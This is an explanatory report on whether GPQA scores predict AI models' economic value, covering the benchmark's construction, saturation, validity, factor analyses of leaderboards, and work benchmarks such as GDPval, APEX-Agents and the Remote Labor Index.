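# Do Expert-Designed AI Benchmarks Such as GPQA Predict Economic Value?

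## What GPQA tests and what it would mean for it to predict economic value

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. David Rein and seven colleagues introduced GPQA in November 2023, and it became one of the scores AI developers usually report when they release a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. In three years the best scores rose from slightly above guessing to about 96%.

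A company choosing which model to buy, or an economist forecasting AI's effect on productivity, would like to infer something about paid work from a GPQA score. Whether they can depends on what the test requires and on what they mean by "predict" and "value".

### How the authors built it

The main set has 448 questions, according to Steel, a site that collects AI leaderboards. Specialists wrote the questions and then tried to answer one another's. One expert from the same field attempted each question and commented on it, the writer revised it once, and a second expert attempted the revised version. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried, with full access to the web, and spent more than 35 minutes per question on average. The test is called "Google-proof" because these people failed. Writers and validators earned almost $100 an hour on average, and the dataset cost about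 $120,000, or roughly two hours of skilled labour per question.

In GPQA's full, unfiltered question set, expert validators chose the question writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting cases where they later described their own mistake. Up to about a quarter of these questions may therefore have been wrong or ambiguous. Non-experts chose the writer's answer 34% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

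The authors addressed this by filtering the questions to create GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset that developers usually report. It includes only questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a demonstrable mistake. For each question, at most one of the three outsiders answered correctly, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*.

Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, the results page of an independent testing firm, gives scores of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts on the 198 questions in the Diamond subset, but those figures are for the full GPQA collection. The 34% cannot be right for Diamond, because the selection rule allowed at most one in three non-experts to have answered each question correctly, which limits their average to 33%. UK Government BEIS's *GPQA*, the documentation of a British government version of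 the test, lists 69.7% for experts. The original validators' scores cannot provide a fair baseline, because their correct answers were used to select the questions. Claims that a model has reached or passed "PhD level" on GPQA therefore depend on a fairly uncertain estimate of human performance.

One sample question describes two short-lived quantum states and asks which of four energy gaps would let an observer tell them apart. The solver has to recall that a short-lived state has no sharp energy, and that the blur is roughly ħ/τ, Planck's reduced constant divided by the lifetime. The solver then works out the blur for both states, sees that the shorter-lived one has the larger blur, and picks a gap that exceeds it. An estimate to the nearest power of ten is enough. Other questions require knowledge that people pick up in the laboratory. For instance, a worked example that comes with the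 test depends on laboratory slang for two compounds that a chemist has failed to separate. Anyone can look up the formula or the slang, but an outsider first has to know what to look up.

According to the software vendor MindStudio, Rein says the idea for GPQA came from thinking about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer. He and his colleagues were not trying to forecast commercial usefulness. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) traces the oversight problem to the difficulty of verifying solutions as models take on more complex work. To study it, researchers need questions whose answers specialists know but intelligent outsiders cannot find. The gap between experts' and outsiders' scores on GPQA fits that need closely. Each question also has a single correct option, so researchers can check whether a supervisor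 who relied on a model reached the right answer.

### From near-guessing to the ceiling

Vals AI ran the Diamond questions on well over a hundred models, so its results give a reasonably consistent history. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 scored 31%, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o 50%, the reasoning model o1 73% and GPT-5 86%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, reached 95%. Keenable's *Claude's highest reported GPQA score rose 59.4 points in 27 months* shows a similar rise in Anthropic's published scores, from 31.9% for Claude 2.1 in the month GPQA came out to 91.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

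Different sources report very different scores for the same model. Keenable lists 84.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Vals AI measured 75%. The gap is wider for GPT-5.1, which scored 65% when UK Government BEIS tested it and 87% when Vals AI did. The most likely explanation is a difference in settings, such as how long the model may reason before it answers.

Evaluators agree well on the top scores. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, at 96.3%, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 96.0%. These scores correspond to seven or eight wrong answers out of 198, some of which may be due to flawed questions. The filtering for Diamond removed most bad questions, but an expert can agree with a flawed answer for the wrong reason. Past a certain point, a model improves its score partly by guessing what mistakes the question writers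 made.

GPQA is saturated, meaning that leading models score so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them. On the Vals AI board, 26 models score between 90% and 95.5%, a spread of about ten questions. The standard error of a score is √(p(1−p)/n), or about 1.5 percentage points for a score of 95% on 198 questions. Assuming two models' results are independent, their scores must differ by about four points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and hardly any neighbouring models on the board differ by that much. Saturation is common; *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a finding that nearly half of sixty benchmarks are saturated.

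Vals AI has archived GPQA and no longer runs it on new models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it under "Legacy Evaluations", and the firm's current index combines nine other tests, six of which let the model use tools.

### What the format leaves out

Suppose a plant manager asks a chemist at a manufacturer why yields have dropped on one production line. The request leaves out most of the information she needs, which is spread across instrument files, a supplier's email and the memory of a technician who is on holiday. Several explanations fit, and she has no list of four answers to choose from. The manager may really want to know whether to stop the line. If the chemist is wrong, the company loses a week of output.

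A GPQA question contains everything the solver needs, and exactly one option is correct. The solver has no files to open and no client to question or satisfy, and a mistake loses one mark out of 198. The options can also help. One expert validator remarked that the solver could have answered a question on quantum computing by elimination, by checking which options met a couple of basic conditions. The score is simple accuracy, so a lucky guess scores the same as knowing the answer, and "I don't know" scores zero.

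GPQA is still useful as an exam. Leaving out the complications of real work isolates one ability and lets anyone repeat the measurement easily. A low score is also informative, because a model at 31% cannot be relied on for specialist questions in these sciences, whatever software surrounds it. A high score removes that reason for failure but not the others.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts, found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Exam-style science questions like GPQA's belong to a larger group, 37% of the total, which the reviewers call representative tasks.

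The format also doesn't test models as agents, which is how businesses increasingly use them. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or code. It runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, instructions and time limits, and the choice of scaffold can greatly affect its performance. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of navigating unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own scaffold and 62.7% with a neutral one, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A buyer gets a model and a scaffold together, and GPQA, which uses one prompt and one answer, doesn't measure how well the combination works.

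### Value and validity

The economic value of a piece of work is what it is worth to whoever pays for it, minus the cost of producing, checking and correcting it and the expected cost of errors. As a formula:

V = W − (c_produce + c_check + c_correct) − p × L

W is the value of the finished work, p the chance that a serious error gets past the checks, and L the loss if one does. Suppose a technical memo is worth $400 to a firm. A model drafts it for $2, and a specialist spends $150 worth of time checking and correcting it. If 4% of the memos still contain an error that costs $2,000, the expected loss is $80 and the firm gains $168 per memo. If the error costs $10,000, the expected loss is $400 and the firm loses $152 per memo, even though the model is just as accurate. A benchmark score can at best help estimate p and some of the costs. W and L depend on the customer's business, so they can't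 be measured by testing the model.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if these were the capability itself. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 53% offered any evidence about construct validity.

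*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested AI agents that analyse biological data by withdrawing or reversing the data on which the answers were supposed to depend. The agents often noticed the change but gave the original answer anyway, and the benchmark still awarded 77% of its credit after the data were withdrawn. The score therefore did not mainly measure the ability to draw conclusions from the data supplied.

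Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts a result outside the test. For AI systems, that result is usually performance in deployment, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines the term that way. A test can measure what it is meant to measure and still lack predictive validity. For example, GPQA might measure scientific reasoning perfectly but predict little about how well a model would work in a law firm or a factory. It could also measure reasoning badly and still predict deployment performance fairly well, because newer models tend to be better at most things, including GPQA.

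Even within science, success at one task does not guarantee success at another. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) states its finding in its title. *pAI/MSc* (2026), which describes a system for writing machine-learning papers, warns that a system can do well on GPQA and still fail to produce a coherent paper with proper evidence. This warning is the judgment of people who build such systems, not a measured failure rate.

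### Three different predictions

People who say that GPQA does or does not predict economic value may mean any of three things, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

The ranking claim is that, of two models, the one with the higher GPQA score is more useful. Testing it would require giving both models the same jobs in comparable scaffolds, having people judge the results without knowing which model produced them, and repeating this for many pairs. Each pair should be models that a buyer could choose between at the same time, because showing that a 2026 model beats a 2023 model on both GPQA and office work is easy but doesn't help a buyer make that choice.

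Among current models, a higher GPQA score does not always mean a more useful model. In OpenAI's comparison, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on GPQA Diamond, 95.3% to 93.7%, but trails it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of hard command-line tasks, 19.1% to 55.8%. Which model is more useful also depends on the job. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 on a broad index of capabilities, 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

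List prices are weak evidence for the same conclusion. On the Vals AI board, Fable 5.1 leads the Chinese model MiniMax-M3 by less than one point, but its list price per unit of text written is about forty times as high. Customers who pay that price are presumably buying something GPQA does not measure. However, the price per unit of text is not the price per finished job, and a list price does not show how many people pay it.

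The capacity claim is that a model's GPQA score shows how much work it can do. GPQA could rank every model correctly without showing whether the best can do 5% or 80% of a chemist's job. Estimating that share would require a representative sample of the occupation's tasks, weighted by the time or money they take up, with a standard for what counts as done. A score of 96% on Diamond is not such an estimate. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model with that score, completes 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of workflows across business software. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

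The results claim is that higher scores lead to more money or output. Even a perfect work test could not establish this, because the result depends on what people do with the model. Firms have to adopt it and reorganise around it. If every competitor has the same model, prices may fall and the gain may go to customers, so that output rises but profits do not. The evidence would have to come from trials that compare workers with and without a model, and from company accounts and national statistics, with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Statistical analysis of benchmarks cannot provide that evidence. Zhu analyses 421 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, four of them stand-ins for paid or agentic work, and explicitly excludes external economic impact.

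### The chain from score to value

A high GPQA score translates into economic value only if several conditions hold. Models that do well on GPQA must also do well on tests whose tasks resemble paid work, such as OpenAI's GDPval. They must still perform well when the data are messy, the conversation is long and the software is awkward to use. Someone responsible for the work must find the output good enough to use, and checking it must not use up what the model saved. Privacy rules and approval procedures must permit the use. Someone must cover the losses from any remaining errors, at a price that still leaves a gain. People must work faster or better with the model than without it, and enough of them must do so for the effect to appear in company and national statistics.

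Even strong evidence for each link between GPQA scores and economic value would not establish that the scores predict that value. Reynolds (2026) makes this point in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* about a similar chain, which runs from benchmark responses to a product's output, to the work after human review, to the consequences. One study may show that a model answers legal questions well when given the relevant text. Another may show that lawyers at a firm produce good memos with a product that searches for the text itself. Both findings can be correct without the first supporting the second, because the studies differ in the system, the cases and the measure of success. Vendors of legal research tools had advertised their products as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) based on how they had built them, but a later evaluation, which Reynolds cites, found hallucinations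 on more than 17% of queries.

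## How closely GPQA scores track scores on work benchmarks

Models that do well on GPQA usually do well on other tests too, including tests built from paid work. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks pair by pair and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order reverses the other. Benchmarks in the same category agreed only a little better (0.79) than benchmarks from different categories (0.68). Much of this agreement, however, comes from comparing old models with new ones.

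### Zhu's leaderboard study

The most detailed evidence on work benchmarks comes from Zhu, who captured the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis on 6 July 2026. Artificial Analysis runs every model itself under one set-up, so the scores are comparable. The snapshot held 548 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting. Zhu dropped configurations with too few scores and benchmarks with scores for fewer than 60 models, leaving 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks.

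Four of the twelve are work benchmarks, which Zhu calls "economic". *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations. Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of command-line tasks. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, the model uses software tools to deal with simulated customers. The other eight, which include GPQA Diamond, cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and instruction following.

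Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, because few models have been tested on the newer work benchmarks. Zhu's main results come from those 96, so they apply to recent, strong models and perhaps not to the rest of the market.

Across the 66 pairs of benchmarks in this group, the rank correlation averaged 0.79 and was always positive. The work benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. But Zhu shows the correlation between GPQA and GDPval, the pair most relevant here, only as a cell in a heatmap.

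### One dominant factor

Factor analysis is a way of summarising a table of correlations by asking whether a few hidden quantities could have produced it. Psychologists developed it for exam marks. Pupils who do well in French tend to do well in history, and some general ability might account for both. For AI models the equation is the same:

z_j = λ_j1 f_1 + λ_j2 f_2 + … + ε_j

Here z_j is a model's score on benchmark j, rescaled so that benchmarks are comparable. Each f is a factor, which models have in different amounts. Each λ is a loading, which measures how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor, and ε_j is the part of the score that benchmark j shares with no other benchmark. With a single factor, two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The software searches for loadings that reproduce all the correlations as closely as possible, and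 the researcher then names the factors.

When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, the variation that the benchmarks share. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu checked whether each one's eigenvalue, a measure of its strength, was higher than random data would produce. The first factor's eigenvalue was 9.53, compared with 1.79 for random data, but the second's was only 0.91, below the random value of 1.57. By this test there is one factor, and the work benchmarks do not form a separate group.

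Other collections of scores show a similar pattern. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that the first factor accounted for 72% of the common variance on 19 reasoning tasks. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two factors explained over 90% of the variation wherever the scores were complete enough to check.

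This supports using GPQA as a stand-in, because if models differ mostly along one dimension, any decent test will show roughly where a model stands on it. GPQA seems to be an unusually good test for this. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a program to select, one at a time, the benchmarks that best predicted a model's remaining scores, and GPQA Diamond was the first selected in all four versions they ran. With the best five benchmarks, the median error on the whole table was 3.9 points. This somewhat understates the error, because they chose the five using the same scores on which they measured it, and scores on those five count as having zero error.

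### Predicting a work score from the other scores

Zhu also ran a more practical test, predicting scores on each of the four work benchmarks from the other eleven benchmarks. Zhu checked the prediction formula on configurations not used to fit it. Release timing and model scale alone explained 46% of the variance in the work benchmark scores. A simple average of the other eleven benchmarks explained 77%, and a combination of three factors explained 81%.

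A prediction that explains 77% of the variance still misses by about 0.47 standard deviations, so it can separate strong models from weak ones much more reliably than it can separate close rivals. Suppose the errors for different models are independent and follow a bell curve. If the average predicts that model A will score a full standard deviation above model B on the work benchmark, A does score higher about 93% of the time. If the predicted lead is a fifth of a standard deviation, A scores higher only 62% of the time, which is not much better than a coin flip.

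The 77% also reflects predictions from eleven scores together, including those from the other three work benchmarks. GPQA alone would presumably do worse. Zhu did not hide all four work benchmarks at once, which would have shown how well academic tests alone predict work scores.

The gain from 77% to 81% suggests that the benchmarks contain information that a single average misses. This small gain appears with linear methods, which fit best, but reverses with methods based on decision trees. Zhu found a similar gain when predicting the academic benchmarks, so the missing information isn't specific to paid work. The first factor alone explained only 11%, less than release timing did, although it supposedly carries most of what the benchmarks share. Zhu notes that the fitting procedure leaves the direction of this factor poorly determined, which may be the reason, so the plain average looks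 like the safer summary.

The three-factor prediction explained 88% of the variance in GDPval scores. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which scored 95% on GPQA in Vals AI's tests, was one of the models that fell furthest below its predicted GDPval score.

### How much of the correlation is just release date

GPQA scores may track scores on work benchmarks because newer models do better on both. A model from 2026 has had more computing power, newer data and better training than one from 2024, so it will tend to beat the older model at both chemistry questions and spreadsheets, whether or not the two skills are related. Similarly, children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading scores because older children have bigger feet and read better, but shoe size is useless for predicting which eight-year-olds read well.

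Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505). If two benchmarks correlate at 0.79 and date explains half the variance of each, their correlation among models of the same age would be roughly (0.79 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.58. A model that beats another of the same age on one benchmark would still tend to beat it on the other, but exceptions could be common.

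As a check, Zhu subtracted from each score the part that release date predicts and then repeated the factor analysis. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the fall runs from −5 to +33 points, so the data are consistent with no fall. When Zhu counted each model once, instead of once per reasoning setting, the fall was 24 points. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* made a similar correction using model size, which is known for the open models it covers. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

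Both corrections leave a substantial common factor, so time and size don't fully explain the agreement between benchmarks. The part they remove also reflects real improvement, since newer models are better at both kinds of test. An economist who wants to know whether AI systems will do more office work in two years can therefore reasonably use the trend, but it doesn't help a company choose between this season's models, which are all about the same age.

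### A hint that GPQA and work benchmarks differ

After adjusting for date, Zhu looked at which benchmarks went with which of the three factors. Some of the loadings were:

| Benchmark | Academic factor | Work-like factor | Hard-physics factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| GDPval | 0.13 | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.31 | 0.50 | −0.13 |
| τ³-Banking | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
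| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | −0.12 | 1.01 | 0.03 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 0.86 | −0.13 | 0.02 |

All four work benchmarks load mainly on one factor, which is almost unrelated to GPQA. Taken at face value, this would mean that among models of the same age, GPQA and GDPval measure different things.

The three-factor result is exploratory and somewhat tentative, because Zhu's rule for counting factors supported only one. The loadings are also imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.44 to 0.99 for GDPval and 0.10 to 0.78 for τ²-Bench. The factor names fit the benchmarks only loosely. IFBench, which tests instruction following, is grouped with GPQA, though following instructions is surely part of office work. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises made-up answers, is grouped with the work benchmarks.

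GPQA's loading of 0.01 means that GPQA scores give no further information about the work-like factor once a model's position on the other two factors is known. GPQA and GDPval scores can still be correlated, because the factors themselves are correlated. The first two each correlate with the third, work-like factor at about 0.7. If the first two correlated with each other at 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, the loadings in the table would imply a correlation of about 0.5 between GPQA and GDPval.

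Still, other work supports the idea that models differ in more than overall strength. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated a single capability number for each of 179 models from their scores on 38 benchmarks, then compared the scores this number predicted with the actual ones. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do better than predicted on the image test. The paper cites an earlier analysis by Greg Burnham, who found a second dimension in much the same data and used the name "Claudiness" for its pattern of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. A firm that wants a coding assistant would care about that dimension, and GPQA isn't designed to measure it.

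### GPQA on its own

Few studies compare GPQA alone with something resembling work. The most direct is *TRUEBench* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2025), for which Samsung researchers wrote 1,329 requests in 12 languages, based on how people used the company's in-house assistant. An answer passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, including requirements the user would expect without stating them. Across 31 models, GPQA Diamond scores explained 73% of the variance in pass rates (a correlation of 0.85). MMLU-Pro, a broader multiple-choice exam, explained 83%.

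That is a strong result for an exam with no office tasks, but some models ranked very differently on the two benchmarks. Microsoft's Phi-4 came 8th on GPQA and 24th on TRUEBench, while Gemini 1.5 Pro came 19th on GPQA and 9th on TRUEBench. Park and colleagues suggest that developers may tune some models for conventional benchmarks at the expense of practical constraints. The models in the study are also old now. OpenAI's o1, one of the best, scored about 77% on GPQA, so there was plenty of room for models to differ.

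Ho and colleagues offer a second comparison. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steep it is. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The paper then checked the capability numbers against time horizons from the evaluator METR, which measure how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below a set level. The combined capability number explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

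GPQA tracked time horizons more closely than most single tests did, but less closely than a combination of many. However, the time-horizon data cover several years of models. Epoch AI warns that such a span raises correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task, and it gives METR's time horizons as an example. Epoch's current capability scale would be no better for checking GPQA against GDPval, because both are among the 59 benchmarks that Epoch AI says it uses to calculate the scale.

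*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) compares occupation-specific tests with general capability benchmarks as predictors of GDPval scores. The researchers generated 50 workplace requests for each of 43 occupations that GDPval also covers, and a language model compared the answers of ten models with those of a reference model. The resulting scores had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupations. In most comparisons, the occupation tests predicted GDPval scores as well as or better than the general benchmarks did, and seven of nine results were statistically significant.

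The correlation is positive, but ten models are very few. For a single occupation, a correlation of 0.67 across ten models has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces the effect of quirks in the questions, but every occupation uses the same ten models. These range from Llama 3.3 70B to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they differ in quality much more than the top models a buyer would choose between. The best argument for such tests may be that they are cheap to produce. Wan and colleagues estimate that their questions cost less than $1,000, and GDPval's more than $500,000.

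### Why the correlation can vanish among today's leading models

There is little variation among the top GPQA scores to correlate with scores on work benchmarks. A score of 90% has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3 points if their errors are independent. If one model is truly better by one point, GPQA will rank the two in the wrong order about 37% of the time.

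Treating the two scores as independent is slightly inaccurate, since both models answer the same questions. The comparison depends on how many questions only one of them gets right. Suppose there are 12 such questions and the first model gets 8 of them right. It leads by four questions, or two percentage points. Tossing a coin for each of the 12 would produce a split at least that uneven 39% of the time.

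Real gaps between models' scores are often smaller. According to the aggregator LabIndex, in June 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 93.5%, a difference of about one question. LabIndex also cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. That would be about 16 questions, enough to determine how all the leading models rank.

Running the test many times helps only a little, because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers but doesn't add to the 198 questions or remove differences in settings. Epoch AI ran the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times and got an average of 55%, where Anthropic had reported 65%. That gap is larger than the range of scores among the current leaders, and Epoch attributed it to evaluation settings.

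Even without any noise, a narrow range of scores weakens a correlation. Height is a good predictor of success at basketball in the general population and a much poorer one among professionals, who are nearly all tall. Statisticians call this restriction of range, and if the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, there is a formula for it:

r′ = u r / √(1 − r² + u² r²)

Here r is the correlation in the wide group, r′ is the correlation in the narrow group, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the narrow group divided by that in the wide one. If the wide group's GPQA scores are spread evenly from 40% to 95%, their standard deviation is about 16 points. The 26 leading models on the Vals AI board score between 90% and 95.5%. If scores in that band are also evenly spread, their standard deviation is about 1.6 points, so u is 0.1. With r at 0.79, the average correlation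 between GPQA and a work benchmark in Zhu's data, r′ is 0.13.

In this example, the relationship between the two tests stays the same, but the correlation is 0.79 across several generations of models and only 0.13 among the leaders. The exact figure depends on the straight-line assumption. Near the ceiling, one extra GPQA point may reflect a larger gain in ability than it does at 60%, which would make the fall less severe. Sampling error, which the calculation leaves out, would make it more severe, since a standard deviation of 1.6 points is no larger than the sampling error of a single score in that band.

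Zeng and Papailiopoulos found the same pattern using far more information than one exam score. They hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The completed rankings put two models in the right order 84% of the time overall, and 92% of the time when the models were at least five points apart. Models with close scores were harder to order, and nearly all the leaders on GPQA have close scores.

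A buyer who sees a 20-point gap on GPQA has good reason to expect a gap on work benchmarks, but a two-point gap gives little reason to expect one. Buyers would do better to compare models of similar age on tests that still separate them, preferably tests close to the intended job. Zhu likewise concludes that leaderboards should report the work benchmarks separately, even though one overall index captures most of the differences.

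### Tests compared with tests

These correlations are all between test scores. None of the studies measured what a customer paid for a piece of work or what it cost to check. Scores on two benchmarks can also correlate because the benchmarks make the same simplifications. If both supply clear instructions and all the necessary files, a model may do well on both even if it is very bad at working out what a client wants from a vague request.

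Correlations also can't test the capacity claim, because halving every model's score on a work benchmark would leave the benchmark's correlation with GPQA unchanged. The GDPval scores in Zhu's data are ratings from head-to-head comparisons and have no fixed maximum. They show which model's work judges preferred, but not whether anyone would have accepted it.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on work benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can take over whole digital professions. Their expectation is reasonable, but testing it would require data on jobs and payments, which leaderboards don't include.

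## How benchmarks of paid work are built, scored and limited

Anthropic reported a GPQA Diamond score of 91.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026 the same model scored 30% on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks for bankers, consultants and lawyers, and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects. Work benchmarks produce different results from one another and from GPQA, mostly because their designers choose different tasks and count different things as success.

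Brand and Burnham reviewed three of these benchmarks in February 2026, and most of this comparison comes from their review:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Mercor | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 480 (all public) | 240 (10 public) |
| Origin of tasks | Written by professionals | Written by professionals | Past freelance jobs |
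| Usual output | Office documents | Text answer | Video, images, 3D models, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Judge | Human experts | AI model with a marking scheme | Human evaluators |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

### GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by the tasks' relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

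Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, modelled on their own work. Each task went through about five human reviews. In one task, the model plays an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer preparing a quote for a prospective client. It receives the client's request and a price spreadsheet, and must find certain World Health Organization standards on the web and deliver an Excel file.

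Experts from the same occupation score the 220 public tasks by comparing unlabelled deliverables by models and human professionals. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties. GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score of 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

That does not mean a client would have used 74% of the files, since a grader can prefer the better of two unusable reports or reject a usable one because the human's is better. The comparisons are also not perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues mention that OpenAI's models often used em dashes and that Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

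The graders also give the same verdict only 71% of the time. If every comparison had a winner and a loser, and each grader independently picked the better deliverable with probability q, two graders would agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.71 when q is about 0.82. On those assumptions, a model whose work was always better than the human's would win only about 82% of comparisons, and one whose work was always worse would still win about 18%. Ties complicate the calculation, but scores near 0% or 100% are unlikely however good or bad a model's work is.

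With 220 tasks, the overall score has a standard error of about three points. Results for a single occupation are much less precise because each occupation has only five public tasks. Grading several attempts at those five tasks makes the occupation's result more reliable but doesn't make the tasks more representative of the occupation.

### APEX-Agents

Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce data for AI developers, covers fewer jobs with APEX-Agents. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers devised the tasks. These went through several rounds of review, some of which used language models to make them harder. Harder tasks help distinguish between strong models, but the changes may have made the tasks less typical of these professionals' daily work.

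The model works on a simulated office computer with applications and far more files than it needs. In one task, it has to calculate the net present value of a company's payments to shareholders if the company converts to a real estate investment trust, a type of property company with special tax treatment. The folder holds documents about the company and a spreadsheet for the calculation, along with files on unrelated companies and projects. The model has no web access and has to identify the relevant files.

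The output is a text answer in about 90% of the tasks and a file in the rest. An AI judge checks it against a list of facts that a correct answer should contain. Brand and Burnham consider an AI judge reasonable here because the items on the list are fairly objective. The score measures how often models reach the right answer to a hard, well-defined question when working from a cluttered folder. It is weaker evidence of whether a partner at the firm could send the work out or whether a client would be satisfied with it.

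### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from jobs that clients had already paid for. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, they collected 550 projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and kept 240. They excluded work that requires physical labour, direct contact with the client or a long wait for results. They also kept only projects whose output evaluators could judge by looking or listening, which tilts the index towards design, video and 3D work.

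One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone instead of the emerald-cut one. The AI model receives a reference photo and a table of specifications, and has to deliver a 3D model of the ring and photorealistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) describes the attempt by Anthropic's Fable 5 as much better than those of earlier models but still unprofessional, because the prongs holding the stone are crude.

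Three evaluators compare each deliverable with the one the freelancer sold and vote on whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Of the three benchmarks' measures, this is the closest to an acceptance rate, the share of outputs that the person responsible would use or pay for, although no actual client makes the decision.

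Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but evaluators will agree most of the time if nearly every project fails. Two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. In the first round of results, the best agent passed only 2.5%. If the agreement figure comes from that round, it doesn't establish that the judgments are sound, though they may be.

The automation rate also gives a $100 job the same weight as a $5,000 one. The projects cost the original clients about $144,000 in total, with a median of $200, so the cheaper half can be worth at most $24,000, or 17% of the total. A model could therefore complete many projects that are worth little in total. This probably isn't happening on a large scale, because success rates on RLI are no lower for projects that took the freelancers longer, and longer projects tended to pay more.

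### Scores from October 2025 to November 2026

The best RLI score has risen quickly. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240:

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

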